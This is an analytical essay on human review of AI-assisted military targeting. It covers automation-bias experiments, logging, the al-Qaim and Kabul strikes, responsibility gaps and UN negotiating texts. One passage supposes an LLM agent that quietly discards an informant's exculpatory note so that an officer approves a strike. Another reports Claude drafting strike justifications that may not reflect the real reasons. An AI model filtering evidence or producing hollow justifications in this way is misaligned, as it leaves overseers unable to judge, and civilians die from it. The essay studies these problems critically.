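Eighty-six seconds is the interval between strikes, which equals the time spent on each target only if one team handles them one after another. Twenty teams working in parallel would have 20 times as long, about 29 minutes per target, and nearly three hours if they started five days earlier. We can therefore tell almost nothing about review from a strike rate until we know how many people shared the work and when they began.

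The average also doesn't show how the teams divide their time. Twenty teams have 480 hours between them in a day. If 900 of the targets are plain cases, such as radars that are transmitting, and take ten minutes each, the teams have 330 hours left for the other hundred, or more than three hours each. Dividing the time this way is sensible if somebody has good grounds for calling the 900 plain.

Adding teams does not help at a step that every file must pass through. If one general has to approve all thousand strikes, he is back to 86 seconds for each when working around the clock, or 43 seconds in a 12-hour shift. He can't decide each case in that time, but he may not need to if the teams below him have already decided and were free to drop a target. He is then relying on their judgement, as generals always have, and it would be a mistake to count his signature as a further check.

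What a reviewer checked about a particular name is much better evidence of whether they made a decision than how long the review took. B. reported spending 20 seconds on a Lavender target, which counts against that review mainly because, by his account, he checked only that the target was a man.

### A second look at the same evidence

The invented army that screened 500,000 people put 27,250 on its list, of whom 4,750 were not fighters. Suppose it now has someone review every name. A reviewer who gathers his own evidence catches 80 per cent of the wrong names, while one who sees only what the software used catches 10 per cent. These catch rates are also invented, and the table is calculated on the assumption that neither reviewer strikes off a real fighter.

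| Reviewer | Wrong names caught | Wrong names left | Share of the remaining list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4,750 | 17 per cent |
| Sees only the machine's evidence | 475 | 4,275 | 16 per cent |
| Has independent evidence | 3,800 | 950 | 4 per cent |

The second reviewer may be as careful as the first, but he catches few mistakes because he sees the same misleading evidence the software used, such as records from a phone that changed hands, and nothing in the file contradicts it. With an hour instead of a minute, he could reread those records but would have no new evidence to check them against.

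Armies like to require several approvals for a strike, which can make it sound safer than it is. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander review the names in turn, and each catches a tenth of the mistakes that reach them, 3,463 wrong names remain. It would take 16 such reviewers to do as well as the one with independent evidence. Even that is optimistic, because people who read the same file tend to miss the same mistakes, and the sixteenth reviewer might catch none.

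A reviewer can also lose his independence without noticing. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people classified images with help from an AI that made systematic errors. In one of them, those who had worked with the AI kept making its errors after the help stopped, and they carried the bias over to ambiguous images. An analyst who has spent months confirming a program's choices may classify raw footage as the program would have. An army that wants second opinions should perhaps get some of them from people who have never worked with the program's list.

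Gathering independent evidence on each of 27,250 people, even just an hour of drone footage, would exhaust the drone capacity of most air forces. An army that can't do this has to shorten the list or accept that its reviewers are mostly confirming names.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

The usual reason for doubting that human approval amounts to a decision is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when the available evidence shows that it is wrong. This bias can lead a person either to act on bad advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission).

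Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, a thousand in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only city dwellers. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds they had ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to look and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, after giving an answer, they received advice that was right or wrong at random, and they could then change their answer. The advice came from an AI or a human analyst. The instructions described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

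People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure includes changes from wrong to right and advice from humans, so it is not a rate of automation bias. Among people whom the AI advised, the chance of switching was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. They may be right, but they had few experts to go on, since only 25 people in the whole sample answered both of their questions about AI correctly.

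The most persuasive adviser in the study was the human analyst with extensive training. People therefore defer to other people as well as to machines, and an officer who relies on a respected colleague may also be approving a target without actually making the decision.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the American military academy. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory course, and 236 took part for a tiny amount of course credit. The study compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide and so could tell when the advice was wrong. Their results table shows the bias in 9.0 per cent of the comparison group's trials and 3.9 per cent of the cadets'.

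Those low rates seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the half in which the advice was right and nobody could have shown the bias. The table lists 1,592 trials for the public, which is about the number that would give. When Kahn and colleagues counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and sex, the predicted rates of following it were 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets.

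Kahn and colleagues also report two different rates for how often people changed their answers. The summary tables give 23 per cent for the public and 14 per cent for the cadets, as shares of the rounds in which advice gave them a chance to switch. Where the paper compares the kinds of advice, the overall rates are 11.6 and 6.5 per cent. It does not explain why the second pair is about half the first. Perhaps the second pair counts only some of the switches, such as those in the easier rounds, but divides them by all the rounds. In both pairs, the cadets switched roughly 60 per cent as often as the public. Neither pair measures automation bias, because many of the switches corrected a mistake.

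The public may have followed bad advice partly because they couldn't do the task. They got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, where guessing would give 50, while the cadets got 77 per cent. But the groups still differed in how they responded to bad advice after the researchers allowed for practice scores, so skill at recognising aircraft does not seem to explain the difference. Training might explain it, but the study wasn't designed to show that.

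The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice from a machine. Kahn and colleagues report it in about 45 per cent of trials in both groups and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. But if half the trials had good advice, people would have rejected it nine times out of ten. That rate is hard to believe unless the count includes people whose first answer was already right, so they had nothing to change.

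Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. Their participants, 135 students and then 423 people online, played the commander of a simulated drone. They saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had first shown them pictures of children and of a drone strike's aftermath so that participants would take the task seriously.

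The robot's opinion was random. Most first answers were right, so when the robot disagreed, it was usually wrong. The students reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of these disagreements, and the online group in 67.3 per cent. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent on their first answers to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed, and the online group's fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance.

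The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the choice was theirs, but nobody told them whether their answers were right, so they had little chance of finding out how bad its advice was. Two observers who are each right 72 per cent of the time, and who err independently, will disagree in about 40 per cent of cases, or roughly five times in 12 rounds. The robot disagreed six times, so participants who thought it was at least as good as they were had no obvious reason to reconsider. Participants were also less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that they found advice to kill harder to accept than advice to spare.

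The difference between the two tasks probably explains much of the difference in the results. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants had a guide to check against. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only their memory of a picture they had seen for less than a second, and those who gave way had been less confident from the start. An officer who sees only a name and a score is closer to the second group, but doesn't have even a memory to check against.

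None of these experiments tested serving officers choosing real people to attack, and Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble military procedure. Real officers have more training and more to lose, so they may take more care. But several features of the experiments make deference less likely than it would be with a ranked list. Participants gave their own answer before hearing the machine's, whereas an officer working from a list first learns of a man after the software has picked him out. The advice was also wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, presumably because they stop checking. Neither task could measure errors of omission, such as trusting a program to warn of old intelligence, as some staff reportedly did before the strike on Minab.

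In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers on ethical decisions in war, nobody whom the robot advised mentioned following it blindly, and one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But people can distrust a machine's morals and still believe what it tells them about who is a fighter, and targeting decisions depend mostly on that belief. People's own accounts are also not good evidence of what moved them, so an officer's sincere statement that he made up his own mind is weak evidence that he did.

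Training also cannot correct faulty orders, because even a cadet with perfect judgement would make a mistake by obeying them. Kahn and colleagues observe that if standing procedures require soldiers to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who wrote those procedures are responsible for the error.

### When an agent assembles the evidence

A reviewer who distrusts a score can ask to see the evidence behind it, but that helps less if software has also determined what counts as evidence. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2026) expects agents built on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, to do this. Such an agent takes an instruction in ordinary language, breaks it into steps, carries them out with tools such as databases or drones, checks the results and tries again until it determines that the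 task is done.

Older software for combining sensor data works on rules or categories that people set in advance. A commander could not ask it mid-operation to find which of several trucks held a hostage. An AI agent could take that instruction, search the camera feeds for the colour of the hostage's clothes and report the most likely truck. Davidovic thinks armies will want agents for this ability. Under its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon plans to use them "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Davidovic concedes that it is unclear how far such uses have progressed, and that no public evidence shows a language model is central to Lattice, Anduril's software for combining sensor feeds.

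In her view, the abilities that make agents useful also move judgement away from people. Agents decide when to send another drone and when to ask a human. They work out what an order means and how conflicting reports fit together. They turn a commander's goal into smaller goals of their own, and they remember earlier cases. An agent might recall that tree shade once made a certain type of vehicle look a different colour, and so accept a weaker match the next time. That could be the right thing to do, but it changes the standard of evidence for a strike without any person having chosen to change it.

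She then argues that human judgement in war must at least be a key part of the explanation of why this target was struck and not another. That explanation usually lies in how somebody gathered and interpreted the intelligence. If agents do that work, the remaining human judgement explains very little. She concludes that a person who approves the result is not exercising the kind of judgement that the rules under discussion in Geneva call for.

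Davidovic anticipates the reply that a person still makes the final decision. A prosecutor might charge an innocent man because a police officer told her that someone resembling him was near the scene and that he owns the right kind of gun, but left out a video that gives him an alibi. Although the prosecutor signed the papers, the officer's omission explains the mistake. Davidovic calls a final sign-off in such conditions "little more than window-dressing".

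Suppose an agent prepares the file on the man on the road. It finds the drone video, the phone records and an informant's note saying the phone was sold last month. It rates the informant as unreliable, drops the note, and writes a clear summary that calls the man a probable member of a rocket team. The officer reads the summary carefully. Even if he has an hour, good training and a commander who welcomes refusals, he will still approve the strike, because the agent left out the one fact that would have stopped him.

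Human staff leave things out too. Generals have long relied on information selected by subordinates, and a human analyst's 2019 note about Minab never reached the planners. Davidovic could answer that when staff officers sift the evidence, human judgement still explains the strike, even if it isn't the general's. That is a fair answer for an army as a whole, but it doesn't help the general see what his staff left out.

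Her conclusion is too strong where the approver can check the evidence behind the summary. The prosecutor could have asked the suspect where he was that night. If she had done so and then dropped the case, her judgement would have explained the outcome, whoever prepared the file. An officer is in the same position if they can read the raw reports, ask the agent what it discarded and send someone to check. Davidovic doubts that people could supervise agents in real time, because the agents make too many choices too quickly, and anyone who tried would need another AI to help. This argument is convincing for supervision of every step, but less convincing for a person who investigates one target from scratch.

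She also thinks the people who build and test an agent are too far from the outcome to supply the missing judgement in advance, because the agent will have reworked their intentions and the commander's by the time it proposes a target. Tracing requires someone who understands what the system does, and such a person is hard to find when the agent keeps revising its own plan.

Davidovic thinks agents should not do this work in lethal operations, but she regards a ban as unrealistic. She would rather rely on better testing, and on fixed limits that do not depend on a language model's interpretation, than on a human presence that achieves nothing.

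### Whether software leaves people more time to think

Defenders of machine-driven targeting argue that analysts spend much of their day finding files, matching map references and copying data between systems. If software did that work, analysts could spend the time on questions that need judgement. Kahn and colleagues report that the Maven Smart System let 20 soldiers match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war.

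Suppose an analyst spends an hour on each target, 50 minutes collecting material and ten thinking about it. Software cuts the collecting to five minutes. If she still handles one target an hour, she now has 55 minutes to think. But her commander may notice how fast the software is and ask for six targets an hour. She then has ten minutes for each, five of them for thinking, which is half of what she had without the software.

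On Maven's own figures, if 2,000 people work around the clock on a thousand targets for a day, each target gets 48 hours of staff time. With 20 people, it gets 29 minutes. Most of the lost hours were probably clerical and not worth restoring. Still, an army that kept 200 people would have nearly five hours for each target, and could use some of that time to look for evidence that the software lacks. Good software leaves more time for judgement only if commanders don't use all the time it saves to process more targets or cut staff.

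Software could also improve approvals in ways unrelated to speed. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see a machine's advice, or showing the advice only when they ask for it. An officer can't choose whose names he gets from the list, but he could record his own view of the footage before learning the man's score. A program could also show him the best evidence that the man is a civilian, including any informant's note it had disregarded. Seeing that evidence would have been enough in the case of the sold phone.

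An army could test whether its officers are making decisions when they approve targets. Airport security staff are tested in a similar way when the scanner adds a picture of a gun to the image of an ordinary suitcase and records whether they stop it. In exercises, an army could mix old files on people it now knows were civilians with files on real fighters, and count how many of the civilian files its officers catch in the time they normally have. This measured catch rate could then replace the invented ones.

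## Explaining an attack afterwards and answering for it

The family of a man killed in a strike can learn who approved it from an officer's signature, but not why the army picked him. Article 36, which counts unaccountable killing among its process objections, quotes with approval the view that giving reasons "makes people feel they are treated justly". Taken strictly, the argument is that an attack is legitimate only if someone can later explain why the army attacked that person.

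The word "only" makes this too strong. If an army properly verifies that a man is a fighter, kills him, and then loses his file in a fire, the loss does not make the killing wrong. Whether it was wrong depends on whether somebody had good reasons at the time and knew what they were. Producing those reasons later is a separate duty, but an important one, because outsiders usually have no other way to find out whether they existed.

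The reasons need not be specific to the person killed. "He was a soldier in a building we had verified was a barracks" explains the death of every conscript inside. If the dead person was a bystander, the army has to explain what it was attacking, how much harm it expected, and why it thought that harm acceptable.

### Who can ask for the reasons

Commanders need the full explanation to correct mistakes. If a second-hand phone put one man on the list, the same fault may have put others there. Investigators need the explanation to tell an honest mistake from negligence or a crime. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that we judge people's culpability partly by understanding why they acted. Human Rights Watch adds that states have a legal duty to prosecute serious violations and provide reparations. In its 2006 judgment, Israel's Supreme Court required an investigation after each targeted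 killing.

Survivors need enough information to dispute the army's account, but they don't need the technical details. They may be the only people who know, for example, that the dead man had bought his phone a month earlier. The public has a claim to know what rules the army follows, how often it makes mistakes and who answers for them, but not who its informants are.

These claims are strongest when the victim was a civilian. Enemy armies seldom explain to a uniformed soldier's family why he was killed in battle, and when they do, the family can expect to hear little more than that he was a soldier.

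### Opacity, secrecy and missing records

People often call targeting software a "black box", a term that conflates three obstacles to explaining an attack. The model may be so opaque that even its engineers can't say how it turned a person's data into a score. The army may know how but keep it secret. Or nobody may have kept the records needed to work it out.

Each obstacle needs its own remedy. An army can reduce opacity by choosing a simpler model or by testing how the score changes when the data change. It can overcome secrecy by publishing the file or showing it to an investigator with a security clearance. But it can't make up for missing records afterwards, so it has to start logging its decisions before the strike.

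An army sometimes has good reason to keep the list of features its model uses from the public. If fighters learned that changing phones raised their scores, they would stop changing phones. But this is no reason to keep the list from an inspector the army can trust. The army can also tell a family which phone it was tracking, even if the model is opaque.

Outsiders often can't tell whether an army is withholding an explanation or has none to give, because it can refuse to comment in either case. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes a 2019 attack near Barisha in Syria, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told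 NPR that they were farm workers driving home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

The software's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the number of American strikes Maven aided in Iraq and Syria is still classified. Barakat has not got far enough for the model's complexity to stop him.

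### Explaining the system and explaining the choice

An army can describe how its software works without explaining why it picked a particular person. The family of the man on the road wants to know why the program picked him and not his neighbour, but "The program compares people's phone records with those of known fighters" is true of everyone, whether or not they are on the list.

Suppose the software gave the man a score of 78, the threshold was 70, and 15 of his points came from his phone's visits to the rocket team's house. Without those visits he would have scored 63, and no analyst would have seen his name. If he had bought the phone after the visits, his family could say so, and an investigator could see that he was listed because the software had counted someone else's visits as his. If a colonel had also lowered the threshold from 80 to 70 on Monday, the same score would not have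 put the man on the list on Sunday. A full explanation would then have to include the colonel's decision as well as the phone data.

Removing one feature at a time can mislead an investigator. If the phone's movements and its call history would each have been enough to put him on the list, deleting only one leaves him there. The investigator might conclude that neither mattered, although both came from the same second-hand phone.

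A log that could support an explanation of this kind would have to hold at least the following:

| What the log holds | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The data as they stood at the time, with dates and sources | Whether the evidence was old or concerned someone else |
| The software version, profile and threshold, and who set them | Whether he would have been on the list a week earlier |
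| His score and the steps behind it, including any evidence the software discarded | Which facts made the difference |
| What each person saw, asked and wrote before the strike | Whether anyone decided, and on what grounds |
| A reference linking the target file, the strike and any casualty report | Whether software played a part in this death |
| A way of detecting later changes | Whether anyone has altered the account |

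An autonomous weapon would also have to record what its sensors measured when it found a match. A loitering munition destroys itself and any stored data, so it would have to transmit the readings first, and jamming may prevent that. Only the profile and the launch order would then survive. They would show why the munition was set to detect people with long objects, but not what it detected on this road.

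Targeting software often combines several programs, which makes the log harder to design. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) calls for transparency about each layer of a system and how the layers work together, and describes this as highly challenging. Civilian law has the same difficulty. The European Union's AI Act, which does not cover military uses, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with AI. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) observes that this right is in force without a record that could support it. Even a company that logged everything the Act's monitoring rules require might be unable to say which step determined a disputed decision.

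Explanations that software produces afterwards are a poor substitute for a log. Some techniques estimate which inputs influenced a model's output, but *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that their results may not match how the model actually works and can make people overconfident. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026), which is about institutions such as hospitals, requires a record of the reasoning as it happened, not a summary that someone writes later.

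This is a reason for caution about one reported use of Claude in the Maven Smart System, where, according to Livingstone, it ranks targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The justification would look like an explanation in the file, but it may not describe what produced the ranking or what persuaded the officer. Lawyers sign documents that assistants have drafted, which is fine if they check the grounds and accept them. If nobody did this with Claude's drafts, the army would have a justification for every strike based on reasons that nobody had actually held.

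### The student in al-Qaim

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that killed three American soldiers in Jordan. One missile hit a parked car in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away.

Later that month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said AI had helped choose the targets. Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* reports that algorithms helped narrow down targets for more than 85 strikes. That matches the night's total, so her statement appears to include the strike that killed al-Rawi.

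*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) reports that the military has since given two answers that are hard to reconcile. A spokesperson first said a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

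If the second answer is true, we learn very little from the first. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and says they included no investigation of the technology behind the choice of target. A reader of such files would find no sign of AI even if someone had used it. We therefore still don't know whether software helped pick the car, and Central Command says it cannot find out.

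Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht, infers that the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026). She may be right, but the records might also exist without showing which software contributed to them, or the spokesperson might have been unable to match the casualty report to the target list. In each case, the problem is bad record-keeping, which a label might have solved. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now runs Maven's computer vision, has since created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products.

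A clear answer about AI would explain only part of what happened, because al-Rawi was a bystander. His family also needs to know why the planners did not expect to kill anyone standing beside the car. Central Command told The Independent that it had found no errors in the vetting or in the estimate of collateral damage. The analysts may have followed the procedure correctly, and it still failed to prevent his death.

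The military did admit the death. In December 2024 it said it had more likely than not killed two civilians, though Airwars notes that the military's report did not distinguish between the strike in Iraq and another in Syria. In January 2025 the family received a two-line letter that offered condolences but did not describe the strike. In July 2025 the Pentagon confirmed that one man had died. His brother says the family has received no compensation.

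### The white Corolla in Kabul

People chose the target of the American strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, three days after an Islamic State bomber had killed 13 American troops and many Afghans at the airport. The missile hit a white Toyota Corolla and killed ten civilians, including seven children and the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. Military leaders repeatedly defended the strike until 17 September, when General Frank McKenzie, the head of Central Command, called it a mistake and explained it in unusual detail.

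According to the transcript published by U.S. Central Command (2021), intelligence reports had repeatedly mentioned a white Corolla as part of the next attack. Analysts were watching a compound that they linked to Islamic State when a white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m. and a man there handed over a bag. They followed the car for eight hours and saw men load it with what they took to be explosives. They struck the car at 4:53 p.m., when it was parked about three kilometres from the airport. McKenzie said, "We selected this car based on its movement" at a known area of interest.

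That explains why they attacked this car and not another, whereas Moore's general remarks about computer vision do not explain the choice of the car in al-Qaim. It is also specific enough for others to check. One of the places the car had visited was the office of Ahmadi's employer. Documents that came out later show that part of the evidence was weak. According to Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*, analysts inferred from a package's size and Ahmadi's careful handling of it that it contained explosives.

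The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then spent 45 days on a second investigation and interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part in the operation. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of law. Analysts had noticed the bag partly because the airport bomber had used a computer bag. The video also showed evidence of a child at the compound two minutes before the strike, but Said thought it was easy to miss in the time available.

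The public never got the whole explanation. Said's report was classified to protect sources and methods, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) reports that The New York Times obtained 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's own investigation through a lawsuit and published them in January 2023.

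Nobody was disciplined either. Baldor (2021), in *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians*, reports that the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, followed the recommendations of two generals, who had proposed improvements but no punishments. The head of Ahmadi's organisation called the decision shocking. It may still have been right, since an honest mistake can kill ten people without anyone deserving punishment. But Ahmadi's relatives learned many of the reasons for the strike without seeing anyone answer for it.

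### What software changes

The American military explained its strikes poorly long before it had Maven. According to Airwars, the military's reason for a strike in May 2017 was the speed of a vehicle. The strike killed two civilians, and the military took more than three years to release the files that identify them as children. Software therefore did not create the problems of secrecy and lack of consequences.

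Software can, however, make missing records much harder to replace. Said could ask 22 people what they had seen and thought. U.S. Central Command says its investigators interviewed more than forty witnesses in a 2023 inquiry into another strike. Witnesses forget things and defend themselves, but they can fill gaps in a file. Investigators cannot question a program about a score it gave two years ago, so if the army did not save the score and the data behind it, the inquiry may have to stop there.

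The two cases don't prove this, because they differ in other ways too. The Kabul strike drew worldwide attention, while al-Qaim was one of many places hit on one night. Al-Rawi's family might have received the same two-line letter even if people had found every target without a machine's help.

The number of strikes also matters. A single team that spent 45 days investigating each of 85 strikes would need more than ten years. Most strikes would not call for such an inquiry. But an army that uses software to attack more targets will have more deaths to explain, and will need more investigators or better records.

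### When a log is better than a memory

Defenders of targeting software can reply that it should make better records possible. The people behind the Kabul strike sincerely believed they had seen explosives, but by the time Said interviewed them, they knew they had killed children. A log made during those eight hours would not have changed with hindsight. With good logs, an investigator could also search for everyone whose score depended on a phone that had changed hands, and perhaps find the fault before it led to more deaths, which would be hard to do through interviews if there were thousands of names.

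This advantage depends on what the army keeps. It needs the version of the model it used, because after six months of updates the model may score the same man differently. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so rerunning it may not show what it did the first time. The army therefore also needs the original output and the steps that led to it.

The log must record what people decide as well as what the software does. If it holds every calculation behind a man's score but only the time of the officer's approval, no one can tell from it whether the officer would have stopped the strike had he known about the phone. The officer would also have to write down his reason for approving the strike before it took place. One sentence might be enough, as long as it was about this particular man and the officer could not just accept a sentence suggested by the program.

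Somebody outside the chain of command also has to be able to read the log. Software can solve the problem of missing records, but a family can't learn why a relative was attacked if those records are kept secret. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns that detailed logs can also be used for surveillance. For the invented army that screened 500,000 people, a complete log would include files on the 472,750 people the software did not list.

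### Whether anyone is responsible

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom we should hold responsible if an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The designers could not predict what such a sophisticated machine would do, and may have warned its buyers of that. The commander sent it out but did not choose these victims and could not control the choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow concludes that nobody could justly be blamed, a problem philosophers call the responsibility gap. He argues that using such weapons is therefore wrong, because a war can be just only if someone answers for unjustified killing.

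A responsibility gap arises only if the weapon is unpredictable in a way the commander could not have guarded against. If she sends a simple munition to search a village road for long objects, she can foresee that it may hit a villager carrying a drainpipe, so we can blame her if it does. With software that only proposes targets, responsibility may be spread over so many analysts, engineers and commanders that each can blame another. Good records would help establish who did what.

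*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that a commander remains responsible even when she uses a sophisticated weapon, because she could have left it switched off and could foresee that it might make errors. This is correct but incomplete, since anyone who drives a car can foresee that she might hit someone. We blame a driver for taking an unreasonable risk, not for every death that follows from a reasonable one. The commander similarly answers for how carefully she judged the risk, and judging it carelessly is a smaller fault than deliberately bombing men who are surrendering.

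If the weapon was well tested and carefully used, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the deaths. That may be hard for the families to accept, but the official inquiry into the Kabul strike reached the same conclusion about human errors. Sparrow would need to show why a blameless machine error is worse than a blameless human one.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument as flawed, along with the argument from right reasons. Both have trouble with the word "decides". Sparrow's argument requires the weapon to decide enough to excuse its commander but not enough to be blamed itself. But even if the weapon is only a tool, the people who use it do not always deserve blame for what it does.

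Another solution is to assign responsibility beforehand. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the machines do. In *A Moral Bind?* (2023), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard would allow autonomous weapons only if someone has accepted such responsibility. Brehm's worry that it is unfair to blame people for systems they can't control applies less to someone who volunteers, but an officer whose promotion depends on signing isn't really volunteering.

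Accepting responsibility means little unless the person who accepts it faces consequences that someone else decides. After the Kabul strike, McKenzie said publicly that he was "fully responsible" for it. He was then one of the two generals whom Austin asked to recommend what should follow from Said's findings, and they recommended no discipline.

Military law also has a doctrine of command responsibility, which holds commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes they knew or should have known their subordinates were committing. Oimann, in *Why Command Responsibility May (not) Be a Solution to Address Responsibility Gaps*, examines whether it could apply to autonomous weapons, and notes that it was made for relations between humans. The doctrine requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a machine cannot form criminal intent, so the law would need a new offence, such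 as deploying a weapon without adequate testing.

Designers are answerable if they hide a known defect or exaggerate a weapon's accuracy. Human Rights Watch expects legal obstacles to suing them, and an engineer who never saw the village that was attacked will often have a good defence. A company that could have kept a usable log but didn't has a weaker defence, because it helped make its own part in the killing impossible to trace.

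The state is the easiest party to hold responsible, because it answers for what its armed forces do, whoever or whatever picked the target. A state cannot be imprisoned, but it can investigate, apologise and pay compensation. The United States could compensate al-Rawi's family without first finding out whether an algorithm had flagged the car.

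## Human judgement and control as a legal requirement

An army can keep good logs and give its officers independent evidence without being legally required to. States disagree about whether the law should require a person to take a particular part in choosing whom a weapon strikes, and much of their argument has been about three short phrases.

### Three phrases

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has used the term "human judgment" since 2012. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered the department to update the directive's 2023 text by early September. That text requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The rule governs how weapons are designed, and the word "appropriate" sets no minimum. American officials have explained that the judgement may be about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not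 require manual control of it, so a commander who chooses a stretch of road, a two-hour window and a description of a man to target has made judgements of that kind.

The directive also requires her weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area she intended, or else to stop or request new instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before the department develops or fields them, and in practice they decide which levels of judgement are appropriate.

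The organisation Article 36 brought the second phrase, "meaningful human control", into the debate in 2013. The phrase sets a minimum, because a person whose involvement makes no difference has no meaningful control, but people who agree to it can still want very different things. Asaro wants a human decision in every case, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory doesn't require human approval before each strike. The phrase has also lost support in the talks. The programme of the September 2026 session, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event on the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

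The third phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", comes from the Group of Governmental Experts, where states discuss these weapons in Geneva. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2024 draft would have prohibited armies from using autonomous weapons that operate without such judgement and control. The group's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), omits that prohibition. It describes such judgement and control as "needed" to make the weapons' use comply with international law, and adds that states "should" ensure it through a list of measures.

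"Context-appropriate" also does not specify when a person must exercise judgement. The group's chair asked delegates whether people could sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). If they can, the commander might satisfy the requirement at five o'clock, an hour before the man comes into view.

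All the drafts justify human judgement on the ground that armies need it to obey the law. By the test that separates process objections from outcome objections, this is mostly an outcome reason. If a munition's strikes were always lawful without further human judgement, a state could argue that the context called for none. The drafts therefore don't give the man on the road a right to have a person decide about him.

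### What states agreed in September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September, after three years of drafting. The report is non-binding and contains a set of "elements" for a possible instrument.

It describes autonomous weapons by what they can do. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day's discussion, the chair put on record that a system's intended purpose and primary function do not decide whether it counts as one. The description therefore probably covers a drone that can select its own targets, even if its makers sell it with an operator in charge. The chair also explained that a group of targets counts as chosen by people if it is a particular formation the attackers have identified, but not if it is a class of targets from which the system picks individual objects. The American directive makes much the same distinction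 between a formation of tanks and a model of tank.

The adopted wording is weaker than the December draft at each stage of an attack. Before activation, the draft would have required states to review a weapon's legality, test it in realistic simulations and train its operators. It would also have required them to restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. The following week, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory committee that the agreed elements include measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and expected effects. His speech is recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France told the same committee that details of testing and rules for reviewing modified weapons were missing.

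The December draft would have required a weapon in operation to remain under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations. It would also have barred the weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, and required either that people could deactivate it in time or that it disable or destroy itself. The agreed elements still require human judgement, but Italy's delegate said that people may exercise it "directly or indirectly". France listed limits on a weapon's power to change its own mission among the missing elements. Panama regretted that some of the practical guidance on applying judgement and control was also missing.

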